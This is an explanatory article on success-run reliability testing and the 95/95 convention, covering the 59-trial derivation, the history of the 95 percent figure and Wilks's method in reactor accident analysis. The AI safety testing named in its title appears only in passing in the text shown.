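# Success-run testing and the 95/95 convention: how industries demonstrate reliability with failure-free trials, and whether AI safety testing can use the same methods

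## The 59-unit test and what it assumes

A success-run test demonstrates a product's reliability by putting a number of units, fixed in advance, through the same test and passing the product only if none fails. Suppose a company tests 59 of its prefilled syringes and all of them deliver the full dose. The company can then state with 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of the syringes it makes this way will work, a claim engineers shorten to "95/95". *Deriving the Success Run Theorem* (Jose, 2023) describes the formula behind this claim as one of the most common justifications of sample size for pass/fail data, which record only whether each unit succeeded or failed.

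The claim is weaker than it sounds, since a syringe that fails once in every 25 uses would satisfy it. The two 95s also measure different things. Reliability is the probability that a unit succeeds under stated conditions, and for a stated time where time matters. Confidence is how often the test procedure would give a true bound over many repetitions. The same arithmetic applies to any run of trials that each end in success or failure, including cracks that an inspector must find, miles that a driverless car covers, and prompts that a tester gives a language model. These cases differ in how well the trials meet the conditions that the arithmetic requires.

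### Where 59 comes from

If a syringe design is exactly 95 percent reliable, one syringe works with probability 0.95, two in a row work with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, and by the multiplication rule n in a row work with probability 0.95ⁿ. That probability is 5.1 percent for 58 syringes and 4.85 percent for 59, so the design has less than a 1 in 20 chance of getting through 59 trials without a failure. A less reliable design has an even smaller chance.

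In general, to claim reliability R at confidence C, the tester needs enough trials that a product with reliability R would pass with probability no greater than 1 − C:

Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C, and therefore n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

(The inequality flips because ln(R) is negative.) For 95/95 this is −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4, which rounds up to 59. The same calculation gives the other sample sizes in common use:

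| Reliability claimed | Confidence | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 22 |
| 90% | 95% | 29 |
| 95% | 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 95% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 2,995 |

Demonstrating a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials. Going from 90 to 99 percent confidence at 95 percent reliability also cuts the risk of a false claim tenfold, but it only doubles the number of trials, from 45 to 90. *Sample size required for no failures*, a documentation page for the Python package reliability, illustrates the bottom row with a batch of LEDs that must survive a million on/off cycles. Testing uses the LEDs up, so the buyer has to destroy 2,995 of them to support the claim.

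Statisticians can describe the same procedure as a hypothesis test. Feth (2009), in *Partially Passed Component Counting for Evaluating Reliability*, a thesis on approving safety-relevant vehicle parts, sets it up this way: the null hypothesis is that the part fails too often, and an unbroken run of survivors rejects it. Nothing in the mathematics picks out 95 percent, which is a convention with a history of its own. (The statistician Samuel Wilks also arrived at 59, by a different route that works for measured quantities.)

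### What the confidence figure means

If a thousand companies each made a syringe that was 94 percent reliable and ran the 59-unit test, about 26 of them would see no failures and wrongly claim that their syringes were at least 95 percent reliable. Confidence of 95 percent means that this procedure leads to a false claim no more than 5 percent of the time, whatever the true reliability.

Passing the test does not mean that a product has a 95 percent chance of being at least 95 percent reliable. In the example above, all 26 claims are false. If the thousand companies had made 99.9 percent reliable syringes, about 943 would have passed, and all of their claims would have been true. The share of passing products that meet the standard depends on the mix of products tested, which the 59 results do not show.

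A 2016 symposium talk from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) gives engineers a short explanation of 95 percent confidence: if you repeat the test many times, the result will fall below the limit 5 percent of the time. The 5 percent refers to repeated tests. Engineers could easily misread it as the share of individual units that fail, which is a matter of reliability.

### Bounds, allowed failures and priors

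The calculation can also be reversed to find the failure rate p at which n clean trials in a row would be exactly 5 percent likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which for 59 trials is 4.95 percent. This is the zero-failure bound, the highest failure rate still compatible, at the stated confidence, with seeing no failures. It is a special case of the exact binomial bound named after Clopper and Pearson, which for k failures in n trials is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have probability 1 − C. The 95/95 claim uses the one-sided bound. Using a standard two-sided 95 percent Clopper-Pearson interval by mistake would give an upper limit of 6.1 percent for 59 clean trials, because that interval splits the 5 percent between its two ends.

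The rule of three is a quick approximation that puts the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n trials without a failure. It follows from the equation above, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. For 59 trials the rule gives 5.1 percent instead of the exact 4.95, and for 300 it gives 1 percent.

A test can allow some failures and still support 95/95 if it uses more units. The cumulative binomial distribution gives the sample size for any allowed number of failures, and HBK's *Cumulative binomial for test design and analysis* recommends it for planning tests with few or no expected failures. A plan that allows one failure needs 93 units, and a plan that allows two needs 124. Both give the same protection as the 59-unit test against accepting a product that is only 95 percent reliable, and they are more likely to pass a good product.

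Some engineers prefer a Bayesian version, which does produce a probability that the product is good, at the price of assuming something beforehand. Suppose that before the test every reliability between 0 and 1 seems equally plausible. After n successes in n trials, as Understanding Uncertainty's *Laplace's law of succession* explains, belief about the reliability is proportional to its nth power. The probability that the true reliability exceeds R is then 1 − Rⁿ⁺¹. Setting this equal to C gives

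R = (1 − C)^(1/(n + 1))

and 95/95 now takes 58 trials instead of 59. The saving is always one trial. In *Reliability and confidence for pass fail data* (2021), for instance, a claim that a remote start button works at least 80 percent of the time, at 95 percent confidence, needs 13 presses with the prior and 14 without it.

The choice hardly matters for sample size, but the uniform prior is less neutral than it looks. Before any testing, it assigns a 95 percent probability to the syringe being less than 95 percent reliable, which few manufacturers believe about their own product. Informative priors, built from records of similar products, can reduce the sample much further, but then people can dispute whether those records deserve the weight they are given.

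### Who passes

A bad product might pass the test, but the manufacturer worries that a good one will fail. The table gives the probability of passing under each plan.

| True reliability | 59 units, no failures | 93 units, at most one | 124 units, at most two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 98% | 30% | 44% | 55% |
| 99% | 55% | 76% | 87% |
| 99.9% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |

A graph of such probabilities is the plan's operating characteristic curve. A product that fails one time in a hundred, a fifth of the failure rate the claim allows, has only about a 55 percent chance of passing the 59-unit test. To pass 95 percent of the time, it must be about 99.91 percent reliable, which is one failure in 1,150 units. The 95 percent target matches the standard 5 percent risk of rejecting good product given in *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on acceptance sampling.

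A pass is therefore much stronger evidence against a bad product than a failure is against a fairly good one. A 99.9 percent reliable product is about 19 times as likely to pass as a 95 percent one, while a 95 percent product is only about twice as likely to fail as a 99 percent one. Feth criticizes success runs in the car industry on these grounds, noting that small samples are affordable but frequently lead to the rejection of reliable designs. *Optimized sampling design and rationale for verification and validation* (Cheng, Kupfer and colleagues, 2019) addresses the problem by using the curve to choose plans that a good enough medical product has a high probability of passing.

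Cost favors a 59-unit test over a larger one that allows failures. Eubanks (2010), in *Determining Reliability Requirements and Testing Costs in the Early Stages*, works through the example of a single-use auto-injector for home use that "needs to be 95% reliable". He assumes that about 95 percent of the test units will work and accepts a lower confidence limit of 93 percent. That test takes 321 units and costs about $78,600, at $200 a unit plus labor, facility and fixture costs. At the same prices, a 59-unit test would cost about $18,500. But an injector that really is about 95 percent reliable would fail the 59-unit test about 19 times out of 20, so zero-failure plans suit products that are much more reliable than the claim being tested.

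### What has to be true

The formula will return 59 whether or not its assumptions hold. There are six, and real tests break all of them.

The tested units have to represent production, so Eubanks specifies production-equivalent devices. If engineers build the 59 syringes by hand and set aside the ones that feel stiff, the result describes only hand-built, hand-picked syringes. Mixing sources can also make it unclear what a sample represents. *Statistical Techniques* (Glembin, 2022), a talk by an official of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), includes an inspection finding against a firm that had combined four incoming batches into one lot for sampling.

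Trials have to be independent, and this is probably the easiest condition to break without noticing. Say a machine lubricates syringes in trays of ten, and a fault ruins the whole tray. Then 59 syringes drawn from six trays have an effective sample size of 6, meaning they carry as much information as six independent trials, and the zero-failure bound rises from 5 percent to 39 percent. Sampling from a small lot also breaks independence, but harmlessly. Jose points out that the odds change with every draw when the tester does not put units back. If a lot of 100 contains five bad syringes, a sample of 59 misses all five only about 1 percent of the time, against 4.85 percent in an endless lot, so the formula requires more units than necessary.

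The 59-unit test assumes that every unit has the same probability of failure, or that the tester only needs the average. Suppose one production line makes 90 percent of a company's syringes at 99.9 percent reliability, and a second line makes the rest at 70 percent reliability. Overall reliability is 96.9 percent, so the 95 percent claim is true of the company's output as a whole. But a hospital supplied entirely by the second line would see about three in ten of its syringes fail.

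The sampling plan has to be fixed before testing begins. Suppose a company tests 59 syringes, sees one failure, and then tests 34 more without a failure, because 93 units with one failure also gives 95/95. Each plan is valid alone, but used in sequence they pass a 95 percent reliable product 7.5 percent of the time, so the true confidence is 92.5 percent. The reliability documentation describes two valid ways to proceed after a failure. The company can finish the test and calculate whatever bound the data support, which for one failure in 59 is 92.2 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence, or it can use a sequential sampling chart, which allows for repeated looks. Glembin's examples include a firm that changed its sample size several times, partly in response to complaints, without documenting a statistical rationale.

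The 59-unit test assumes that failure is clearly defined and that the tester detects every failure. Eubanks's injector succeeds only if it actuates, deploys, dispenses and retracts within five seconds. A tester who checks only that liquid comes out would count a half dose as a success. If the check misses one failure in three, the 95 percent confidence bound on the failure rate after 59 apparent successes rises from about 5 percent to 7.4 percent.

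Finally, test conditions have to match use, because the bound applies only to the test distribution, the population of conditions from which the trials come. Eubanks's requirement covers rooms between 15 and 35°C, a range of humidity and air pressure, and up to two years of cold storage. Firing 59 fresh injectors on a laboratory bench at 21°C would not test injectors stored for two years, and neither would firing 2,995 fresh ones.

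### Design verification and the US rules

Medical-device companies mostly use the 59-unit test during design verification. Johner Institute's *Design verification* describes this step as checking design outputs, such as drawings, specifications and the device itself, against design inputs, which are chiefly the product requirements. Much of this needs no statistics, because a reviewer can check a drawing by reading it. Companies need sampling when a requirement concerns performance, such as "delivers the full dose", and units may differ. A syringe can meet every written requirement and still be wrong for its patients, so companies check for that in a separate step, design validation.

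The FDA does not require 95/95. The older US regulation, as Glembin described it in 2022, required written sampling plans with a "valid statistical rationale" and left the numbers to the manufacturer. Its replacement took effect on 2 February 2026, according to FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* page. The current text, in eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), no longer contains the old section on statistical techniques. It requires makers of class II and class III devices (the two higher-risk classes), and of some class I devices, to follow the design and development clause of ISO 13485, the international quality standard for device makers. The 2016 edition of that standard covers statistical techniques and rationales for sample sizes in verification and validation, according to *Setting up a Quality Management System*, a guide from RAPS, a society of regulatory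 professionals. Neither the regulation nor the standard sets a number of units or a confidence level.

The change of wording probably makes little practical difference. FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) judged the two sets of requirements substantially similar overall, and explained that the old rule covered too many kinds of device to prescribe in detail how to design any one of them.

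A firm that picks 59 therefore has to be able to explain why. Glembin's talk includes an inspection finding against a firm that tested the viscosity of two groups of four units after eight hours of simulated use, but did not document a statistical rationale for the plan. The FDA's current instructions, *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026), likewise tell inspectors to record observations about a manufacturer's design procedures and how well it follows them, not about whether a particular design is adequate, safe or effective.

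## How 95 percent became the customary figure

The history of the 95 percent figure gives a firm little help in explaining why it tested 59 units. The confidence level began as a rule of thumb for judging experiments, and the statistician who developed the theory of confidence intervals thought any level would do. The reliability level has no clear origin.

### Fisher's one in twenty

Many measurements scatter around their average in a bell-shaped curve, the normal distribution, whose width statisticians measure by the standard deviation. In *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, Ronald Fisher (1925) noted that a value falls more than 1.96 standard deviations from the average by chance 1 time in 20. He called it "convenient" to treat anything beyond that point as significant. Since 1.96 is nearly 2, a researcher could apply the rule by doubling the standard deviation, and chance alone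 would then produce a false lead about once in 22 trials.

Fisher's limit of two standard deviations also matched an older custom. Researchers before him usually reported a probable error, the distance from the average within which half of all values fall, which is about two-thirds of a standard deviation. *The use of confidence or fiducial limits* (Clopper and Pearson, 1934) describes the traditional practice of trusting an estimate to within three probable errors. That is 2.02 standard deviations, and Fisher noted that the two limits were effectively equal.

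Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance Part XXI* recounts that the economist Francis Edgeworth had already used a stricter limit in 1885, equivalent to 2.83 standard deviations. Chance alone produces a result beyond that limit about 1 time in 200. If engineers had adopted a 1 in 200 risk instead of 1 in 20, demonstrating 95 percent reliability would take 104 failure-free trials.

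Fisher's 1 in 20 also counts deviations in both directions, 2.5 percent on each side. The 95/95 claim uses a one-sided bound, with the full 5 percent on one side. Fisher warned that confusing the two cases changes the probability by a factor of two. If engineers had copied his limit exactly, they would accept a 2.5 percent risk of a false claim and test 72 syringes instead of 59.

In *The arrangement of field experiments*, Fisher (1926) used the 5 percent level to screen agricultural trials, and he wanted repeated success before anyone treated a result as established. *On the past and future of null hypothesis significance testing* (2023) argues that this was sensible because a false positive did less harm than missing a useful treatment. If someone wrongly reported that a treatment improved yields, other researchers would try it, fail to get the same result, and drop it.

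This argument supports using 95 percent in field trials, but it counts against using it in the 59-unit test, where a false positive is a bad product that passes. A manufacturer usually runs a verification test once, so the people most likely to discover the mistake are the patients. If the consequences of errors should set the level, then testing a product whose failure injures people requires a stricter level than a fertilizer trial, and one figure for all products makes little sense.

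### Neyman and the printed charts

The statistician Jerzy Neyman gave "confidence" its present meaning in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934). The paper introduced the confidence interval, a range calculated from each sample by a method that captures the true value in at least a stated share of samples. Neyman called that share the confidence coefficient and described it as "chosen in a quite arbitrary manner". His example was 99 percent. He also used a 1 percent risk of error when he calculated how far off a survey of Polish workers might be for the actuaries who relied on it.

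In 1937 Neyman again let the confidence coefficient be any number between zero and one, fixed in advance, and again worked with 99 percent. But he showed the benefit of using the same level every time. If a statistician works on a thousand unrelated problems, each with its own unknown quantity and kind of data, and gives every interval a coefficient of 99 percent, about 99 percent of the resulting statements will be true.

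The best argument for a shared convention is probably that it limits the overall share of false bounds. If every device maker computed its bounds at 95 percent confidence and reported all of them, including those from failed tests, a regulator would know that no more than about 5 percent of the bounds were false, however different the devices. But the argument would work equally well for a shared level of 90 or 99 percent.

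Clopper and Pearson applied the new theory to proportions, the case that matters for pass/fail data. Their abstract leaves the confidence level open, as "a specified %" of cases, but they published charts for 95 and 99 percent. Readers could use the charts to find confidence limits or plan a sample size without doing the calculation.

Those charts may have done more to settle the custom than any argument. Before computers, an engineer could read the answer for 95 percent confidence off a curve, but had to sum binomial terms by hand for 93 percent. The choice was similarly limited for measured quantities. Neyman built his 99 percent intervals from a table in Fisher's book that listed multipliers only for certain round probabilities.

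Critics have long attacked the practice of fixing the error rate at 1 or 5 percent. In *Frequentist probability and frequentist statistics*, Neyman (1977) quotes one who called it "quite untenable". Neyman complained that this critic sometimes misrepresented him, and he had a fair defence on this point, since he had himself called the choice of level arbitrary four decades earlier.

Science News' *How the strange idea of ‘statistical significance’ was born* reports that the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer prefers to call significance testing "the null ritual." The article argues that investigators learn nothing new by rejecting a null hypothesis. That is much less true of success-run tests, where the rejected hypothesis is that the product fails too often. But the criticism that people use the 5 percent level without asking why applies to these tests too.

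### The 10 percent risk in factory inspection

Factories developed a different custom. At Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s, Harold Dodge and Harry Romig worked out how many pieces an inspector should check before accepting a lot, which is a batch that a supplier submits at one time. The American Society for Quality lists consumer's risk among the concepts that Dodge developed there with his colleagues. Consumer's risk is the chance that a lot passes inspection when its defect rate is exactly at the buyer's limit. It corresponds to one minus the confidence, so a 10 percent consumer's risk means 90 percent confidence.

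In *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, Dodge and Romig (1929) let the buyer choose any value for the risk "according to circumstances". They explained that the right value depends on how well the producer controls the process and on what other checks come before or after the inspection. They drew their charts for 10 percent to illustrate the method. *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) contains lot-protection tables only for a 10 percent risk. Dodge and Romig called this "a value found most useful in practice", appealing to experience at Bell, but did not explain why it was more useful than 5 percent.

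Dodge and Romig's procedure made a 10 percent risk safer than it looks. Whenever a sample contained too many defects, inspectors checked every remaining piece in the lot and corrected or replaced the bad ones. The producer paid for this extra work, so it had a reason to fix its process. Producers also sent many lots, and one that began sending lots at the limit would get five in a row past the inspectors only once in 100,000 times. Dodge and Romig also warned that sampling might not suit a vital characteristic that inspectors could check on every piece. A design verification test usually has no series of lots and no full inspection after a failure, so a company that uses 90 percent confidence there lacks these safeguards.

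The Bell tables also did not favor plans that allow no defects. In one example, the lots contain 1,000 pieces, the buyer's limit is 3 percent defective, and the producer normally runs at 0.45 percent. A sample of 75 with no defects allowed gives the buyer the required protection, but 29 percent of normal lots fail it and need full inspection, so the average is 340 pieces inspected per lot. A sample of 170 with two defects allowed gives the same protection and averages 205. The zero-defect plan required the most inspection on average of the seven plans that Dodge and Romig compared.

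### Reliability from lots to missiles

The 95 percent reliability figure is harder to trace. Dodge and Romig's 1929 paper includes a worked example with a limit of 5 percent defective, which is 95 percent reliability in today's terms, and a 10 percent risk, giving a sample of 130 with three defects allowed. But the example only shows how to read the charts. Dodge and Romig wrote that the limit should be small and depend on economics, and their 1941 tables cover limits from 0.5 to 10 percent defective.

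The Second World War made lot inspection routine in the military. *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982) traces the US armed forces' best-known sampling standard to plans that Bell staff and others developed to assure the quality of wartime material. The standard let the buyer pick an acceptable defect rate from a list that included 2.5, 4.0, 6.5 and 10 percent, but not 5 percent.

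Lot inspection judges parts one type at a time, and missiles showed why that was not enough. Robert Lusser, a German engineer who worked on the V-1 flying bomb and later on American missiles, gave his name to the rule that the reliability of a chain of parts is the product of their individual reliabilities. The rule holds when the parts fail independently and any one failure stops the system. If a missile has 100 such parts and each is 99 percent reliable, the missile works with probability

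0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366

and more than six in ten launches fail. With parts that are 95 percent reliable, the probability is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent, and roughly one missile in 170 works.

For the whole missile to be 95 percent reliable, each of its 100 parts must be 99.949 percent reliable (0.95^(1/100)). Demonstrating that at 95 percent confidence takes 5,841 trials without a failure for each type of part. A part that passes a 59-unit test could therefore be reliable enough for a product with one critical component but far too unreliable for a missile. Engineers can use Lusser's law to derive a part's reliability target from the system it belongs to, and the law gives no reason to prefer 95 percent or any other fixed figure.

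The US military tried to put this reasoning into practice. Electronic equipment, especially vacuum tubes, had failed often during the war, and in 1950 the Department of Defense formed the Advisory Group on Reliability of Electronic Equipment (AGREE). The group recommended better components, explicit reliability requirements for suppliers, and the collection of failure data from the field. Its 1957 report also included a method for dividing a system's reliability target among its units. In the simplest case, where the system needs every unit, a unit with n of the system's N modules must reach Rⁿᐟᴺ, where R is the system's target. For a radar to be 90 percent reliable over a mission, a unit with a fifth of its modules must be 0.9^0.2, or 97.9 percent, reliable over that mission.

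Later military standards kept the system-level view but did not adopt 95 percent confidence. MIL-STD-781, which dates from the 1960s, set out tests for equipment whose reliability is measured in hours between failures. The 1977 revision offered consumer's risks of 10, 20 and 30 percent, with higher risks allowing shorter tests. If the buyer agreed to a 30 percent risk, a contractor could meet a military requirement at 70 percent confidence.

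Neither Dodge and Romig, Lusser, nor the AGREE group argued that 95 percent reliability was good enough for products in general, and the standards that followed them contain no reason for the figure. The figure may have spread because it matches the familiar confidence level and leads to a test that companies can afford.

### Aircraft materials

In aircraft design, the reliability figure depends on what would happen if a part failed. Pieces of the same alloy or composite vary in strength, so designers need a value that nearly all of the material will exceed. An A-basis value is a strength that at least 99 percent of the population exceeds, and a B-basis value is one that at least 90 percent exceeds, both at 95 percent confidence. US airworthiness rules for large aircraft call for the 99 percent figure where a load passes through a single member whose failure would make the component lose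 its structural integrity. They allow the 90 percent figure where other members would safely take up the load if one failed.

These values come from tolerance intervals, which are ranges computed from a sample to cover at least a stated share of the population at a stated confidence. Without assuming how strengths are distributed, engineers can break 299 specimens and use the lowest strength as the A-basis value, or break 29 for a B-basis value. Success-run tests for 99 and 90 percent reliability need the same sample sizes because the arithmetic is the same. Wilks published the method for measurements in 1941, and reactor analysts later adopted it.

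Engineers can test much less material if they assume a distribution for its strength. If strengths follow a normal distribution, they can test 30 specimens and set the A-basis value about 3.06 sample standard deviations below the sample average. With unlimited data the multiplier would be 2.33, and the larger one allows for the uncertainty of having only 30 specimens. This method relies on the assumed shape of the distribution far into its weak tail, where 30 specimens give almost no information.

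The airworthiness rule sets reliability at 99 or 90 percent depending on the consequence of failure, but it keeps confidence at 95 percent in both cases and gives no reason for that figure. NASA, which uses the 90 percent figure at 95 percent confidence for crack inspection, later had to search for the source of its standard flaw sizes. The FDA arrived at a much higher reliability, 99.999 percent, by considering the harm of a missed emergency injection.

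## Reactor accident analysis: 59 runs of one computer model

Reactor analysts also use 59 trials, but theirs are runs of a computer model. The accident they study most is the large loss-of-coolant accident, in which a main pipe breaks, the water that cools the reactor core escapes, and emergency systems have to refill the core before the fuel overheats. Analysts simulate this accident because they can't repeatedly break a main pipe in a working power plant. They run the same program 59 times, randomly varying the uncertain inputs, and take the highest fuel temperature from the 59 runs as an upper limit.

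### From pessimistic to realistic calculations

US rules limit the calculated temperature of the cladding, the metal tube around the fuel, to 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). They also limit how much of the cladding may oxidize and how much hydrogen may form. From 1974, analysts had to show compliance using a prescribed set of pessimistic assumptions called Appendix K. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guide *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989) explains why the agency offered an alternative. Years of experiments had shown that real temperatures would be much lower than the Appendix K results. The rules also restricted how some plants could operate and made engineers spend time on assumptions "known to be nonphysical".

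In 1988 the NRC let companies either keep using Appendix K or use a realistic model, estimate its uncertainty, and show that the results would probably stay within the limits. The current rule in the eCFR requires a "high level of probability" without specifying a number.

Under the 1989 guide, NRC staff would accept a probability of 95 percent, mainly for consistency with engineering practice, since they had already accepted 95 percent for other heat-transfer quantities. The guide did not require a confidence level. An analyst who could justify a normal distribution could use the average temperature plus two standard deviations, which is about the 97.7th percentile. The extra margin over the 95th percentile was meant to cover doubt about the distribution.

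The second 95, the confidence level, came into use with a statistical method that Wilks published in 1941. According to *Sampling strategy and statistical analysis for radioactive waste characterization* (2019), the German nuclear safety institute GRS introduced the method to nuclear engineering in the early 1990s. The reactor maker Westinghouse later built a procedure around it and chose a 95/95 level, which NRC staff approved in *Final Safety Evaluation for WCAP-16009-P, Revision 0* (2004). Other countries had not necessarily settled on these levels. Mendizábal and Pelayo, of Spain's nuclear regulator, wrote in *Regulatory Challenges Posed by the "Best-estimate Plus Uncertainty" Methodologies* (2008) that someone still had to decide on both.

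### Wilks's formula

Analysts list the inputs they do not know exactly, such as how well the fuel conducts heat, the reactor's power when the pipe breaks, and how fast water escapes. They give each input a probability distribution. They then randomly draw one value for each input, and the program simulates the accident and calculates the peak cladding temperature. The analysts repeat this with new draws until they have 59 peak temperatures, and they report the highest.

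Let Q be the 95th percentile, the temperature that 95 percent of all possible runs would stay below. Nobody knows Q, but by definition each run has a probability of 0.95 of landing below it, so all n runs land below it with probability 0.95ⁿ, as with the syringes. The highest result exceeds Q in every other case, which gives

P(highest of n runs > Q) = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

This first reaches 95 percent at 59 runs.

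The calculation works for any shape of temperature distribution, because 95 percent of temperatures lie below the 95th percentile whether they follow a bell curve, trail off toward high values or fall into two clusters. (The formula is exact when the output varies continuously.) This matters because the program combines many inputs in ways that nobody can reduce to a simple equation. An analyst needs 59 runs whether 5 inputs are uncertain or 50. Westinghouse's earlier procedure needed a simplified substitute for the program, called a response surface, to produce enough results.

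If the highest of the 59 temperatures is below 2,200°F, all 59 runs have met the limit, and the analysis has the same arithmetic as a success-run test. Mendizábal and Pelayo show that, for larger samples too, comparing a Wilks limit with the regulatory limit is equivalent to calculating a Clopper-Pearson bound on the share of runs that comply. Unlike a pass/fail count, the temperatures also show how far the runs were from the limit. If the highest is 1,900°F, the margin is 300°F.

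### An unstable limit that is usually too high

The highest of 59 results depends heavily on luck. In *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, Pál and Makai (2005) demonstrated this by drawing samples of 58 from a skewed distribution whose true 95th percentile was 27.7. The maximum of their first sample was about 45. They then drew 1,000 more samples, whose maxima ranged from 22.6 to 132.3. Only 224 of these exceeded the first maximum, because it happened to be high. Before the first result is known, the chance that a second analysis will give a higher maximum is exactly one half. Pál and Makai worry that a regulator who repeats a company's analysis will find a smaller safety margin half the time.

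That would be awkward, but it would not make the company's limit wrong, because two valid upper limits can differ. About 95 percent of such maxima lie above the true percentile (949 of the 1,000 did). The variation does harm if an analyst exploits it. Running five full analyses with fresh random numbers and reporting the lowest of the five maxima would reduce the confidence from 95 to 78 percent. Mendizábal and Pelayo therefore advise regulators to watch whether companies keep or change the random seed, the number that starts the generator, when they redo an analysis after a plant modification or a corrected error.

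The highest of the 59 results also tends to overestimate the 95th percentile. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tested the method at Idaho National Laboratory on a normal distribution, whose true 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. Over 10,000 repetitions, the highest of 59 draws averaged 2.313, which is 41 percent too high. Analysts can reduce the overestimate by running the program more times and taking the second, third or fourth highest result. The last column follows from a formula in Mendizábal and Pelayo's paper.

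| Runs | Result taken as the 95/95 limit | Average limit (true value 1.645) | Overshoot | Chance that a new run falls below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | highest | 2.313 | 41% | 98.3% |
| 93 | second highest | 2.115 | 29% | 97.9% |
| 124 | third highest | 2.034 | 24% | 97.6% |
| 153 | fourth highest | 1.989 | 21% | 97.4% |

The 41 percent applies to the distance from the average, not to the temperature. Suppose calculated temperatures averaged 1,500°F with a standard deviation of 150°F. The true 95th percentile would be about 1,747°F and the 59-run limit would average about 1,847°F, which is 100°F or 6 percent higher. This error is on the safe side, but it could take away some of the operating freedom that realistic methods were meant to restore to plants. Hallee (2019), in *Non-parametric Statistical Safety Analysis Tools to Support ATR Conversion to LEU*, recommends 153 runs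 for the Advanced Test Reactor, a research reactor in Idaho. The reactor's existing method uses 1,200 runs and assumes a normal distribution.

### Whether 95 percent is enough

Pál and Makai's more serious objection is that 59 runs can miss rare dangerous conditions. In *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013), they describe a hypothetical device with 2,500 possible states, 25 of which violate a safety limit. They ran 100 separate analyses of 59 random states each, and 55 found no violation. With 458 runs per analysis, only one in 100 found none.

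They describe the 55 analyses with no violations as falsely concluding that the device is safe. But the 95/95 claim was true in all 55, because 99 percent of the states were within the limit. The example shows that 95 percent is too low a target if violations in 1 percent of states are unacceptable.

NRC staff defended the 95 percent target in their 2004 evaluation. The analysis already assumes that a large pipe has broken and a piece of safety equipment has failed, so they saw no need for a higher probability. The accident is also very rare. In a study of earthquake effects, NRC staff put the probability of a pipe break above a certain "transition" size at probably less than 1 in 100,000 per year. If one in 20 of these accidents exceeded the temperature limit, the probability of exceeding it would be below 1 in 2 million per year. Idaho National Laboratory (2026) found no documented case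 in which the mechanisms it reviewed had completely broken a main pipe. It also described draft NRC guidance that would treat breaks at some locations as beyond what a plant must be designed to handle.

The 95 percent probability in reactor analysis applies only once an accident has occurred, and such accidents almost never happen, so it would be a poor target for something that happens every day.

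### Several limits at once

A plant must satisfy the limits on temperature, local oxidation and core-wide oxidation together, and testing each limit separately can hide a joint failure. Pál and Makai simulated 100 runs with two correlated outputs, each of which broke its limit once, in different runs. Each output therefore had 99 successes, which supports 95.3 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence. Only 98 runs met both limits, which supports 93.8 percent, so the outputs passed separate 95/95 tests but failed the joint one.

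The statistician Abraham Wald had extended Wilks's method to several outputs. With one output, the limit cuts off a single slice of possible accidents, the ones hotter than the hottest run. With two outputs it cuts off two slices, and in the worst case they do not overlap, so their sizes add up. To keep the total under 5 percent with the same confidence, an analyst needs enough runs that at least two of them would land in a region holding 5 percent of outcomes:

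1 − 0.95ⁿ − n × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ ≥ 0.95

Meeting the 95/95 standard takes at least 93 runs for two outputs. For three outputs it takes 124, enough for 95% confidence that at least three runs land in the most extreme 5% of results. Success-run tests that allow one or two failures also need 93 and 124 trials, respectively, because the binomial sums are the same. Westinghouse used 124 runs to cover its three limits.

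Whether a company needs that many runs is disputed. Nutt and Wallis (2004), in *Evaluation of nuclear safety from the outputs of computer codes*, showed that the confidence depends on how the outputs vary together. If a run that is extreme in one output is always extreme in the other, the single-output formula applies and 59 runs are enough. Wald's larger number is for outputs that are never extreme in the same run. The 1989 guide notes that oxidation depends strongly on temperature, so the number needed in practice is probably closer to 59.

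Mendizábal and Pelayo avoid the problem by giving each run a single yes-or-no result, "yes" if it meets every limit. Then 59 runs without a "no" support 95/95, however the outputs are related. Their argument seems right if the only question is whether the plant complies. A company needs the extra runs if it also wants a temperature and two oxidation figures that hold jointly as upper bounds. If all 124 runs meet all three limits, the yes-or-no method supports 97.6 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence, a stronger result than 95/95.

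### Sampled inputs and worst-case inputs

Two assumptions that are hard to satisfy with syringes hold almost automatically here. The runs are independent because a random number generator draws the inputs, and they represent the stated test distribution because the analyst specified that distribution. The program is deterministic, so the temperature varies between runs only because the inputs do. The program must also stay unchanged. NRC's 2004 approval covers a frozen version of Westinghouse's program, and any revision of the approved method counts as a new method that needs its own review.

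Runs that crash can still bias the sample. Analysts can usually get a crashed run to finish by changing a setting such as the time step. If that fails, Mendizábal and Pelayo would allow replacing it with a new random draw only if experts on the program believe the fault does not undermine its ability to simulate the accident. Severe accidents may be the hardest to calculate, so replacing crashed runs without asking why they crashed could remove the hottest results.

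Analysts do not have to sample every input. Under the 1989 guide, they could analyze a range of break sizes, find the worst one, and do the 95 percent evaluation only for that break, provided they could show that it covered the uncertainty for the others. The guide also let them set other uncertain conditions to pessimistic values. Westinghouse's 2004 method samples the break. It gives equal chances to a complete break and a split, and draws the size of a split from a uniform range. But it still uses the worse of the two cases for off-site power, having it or losing it.

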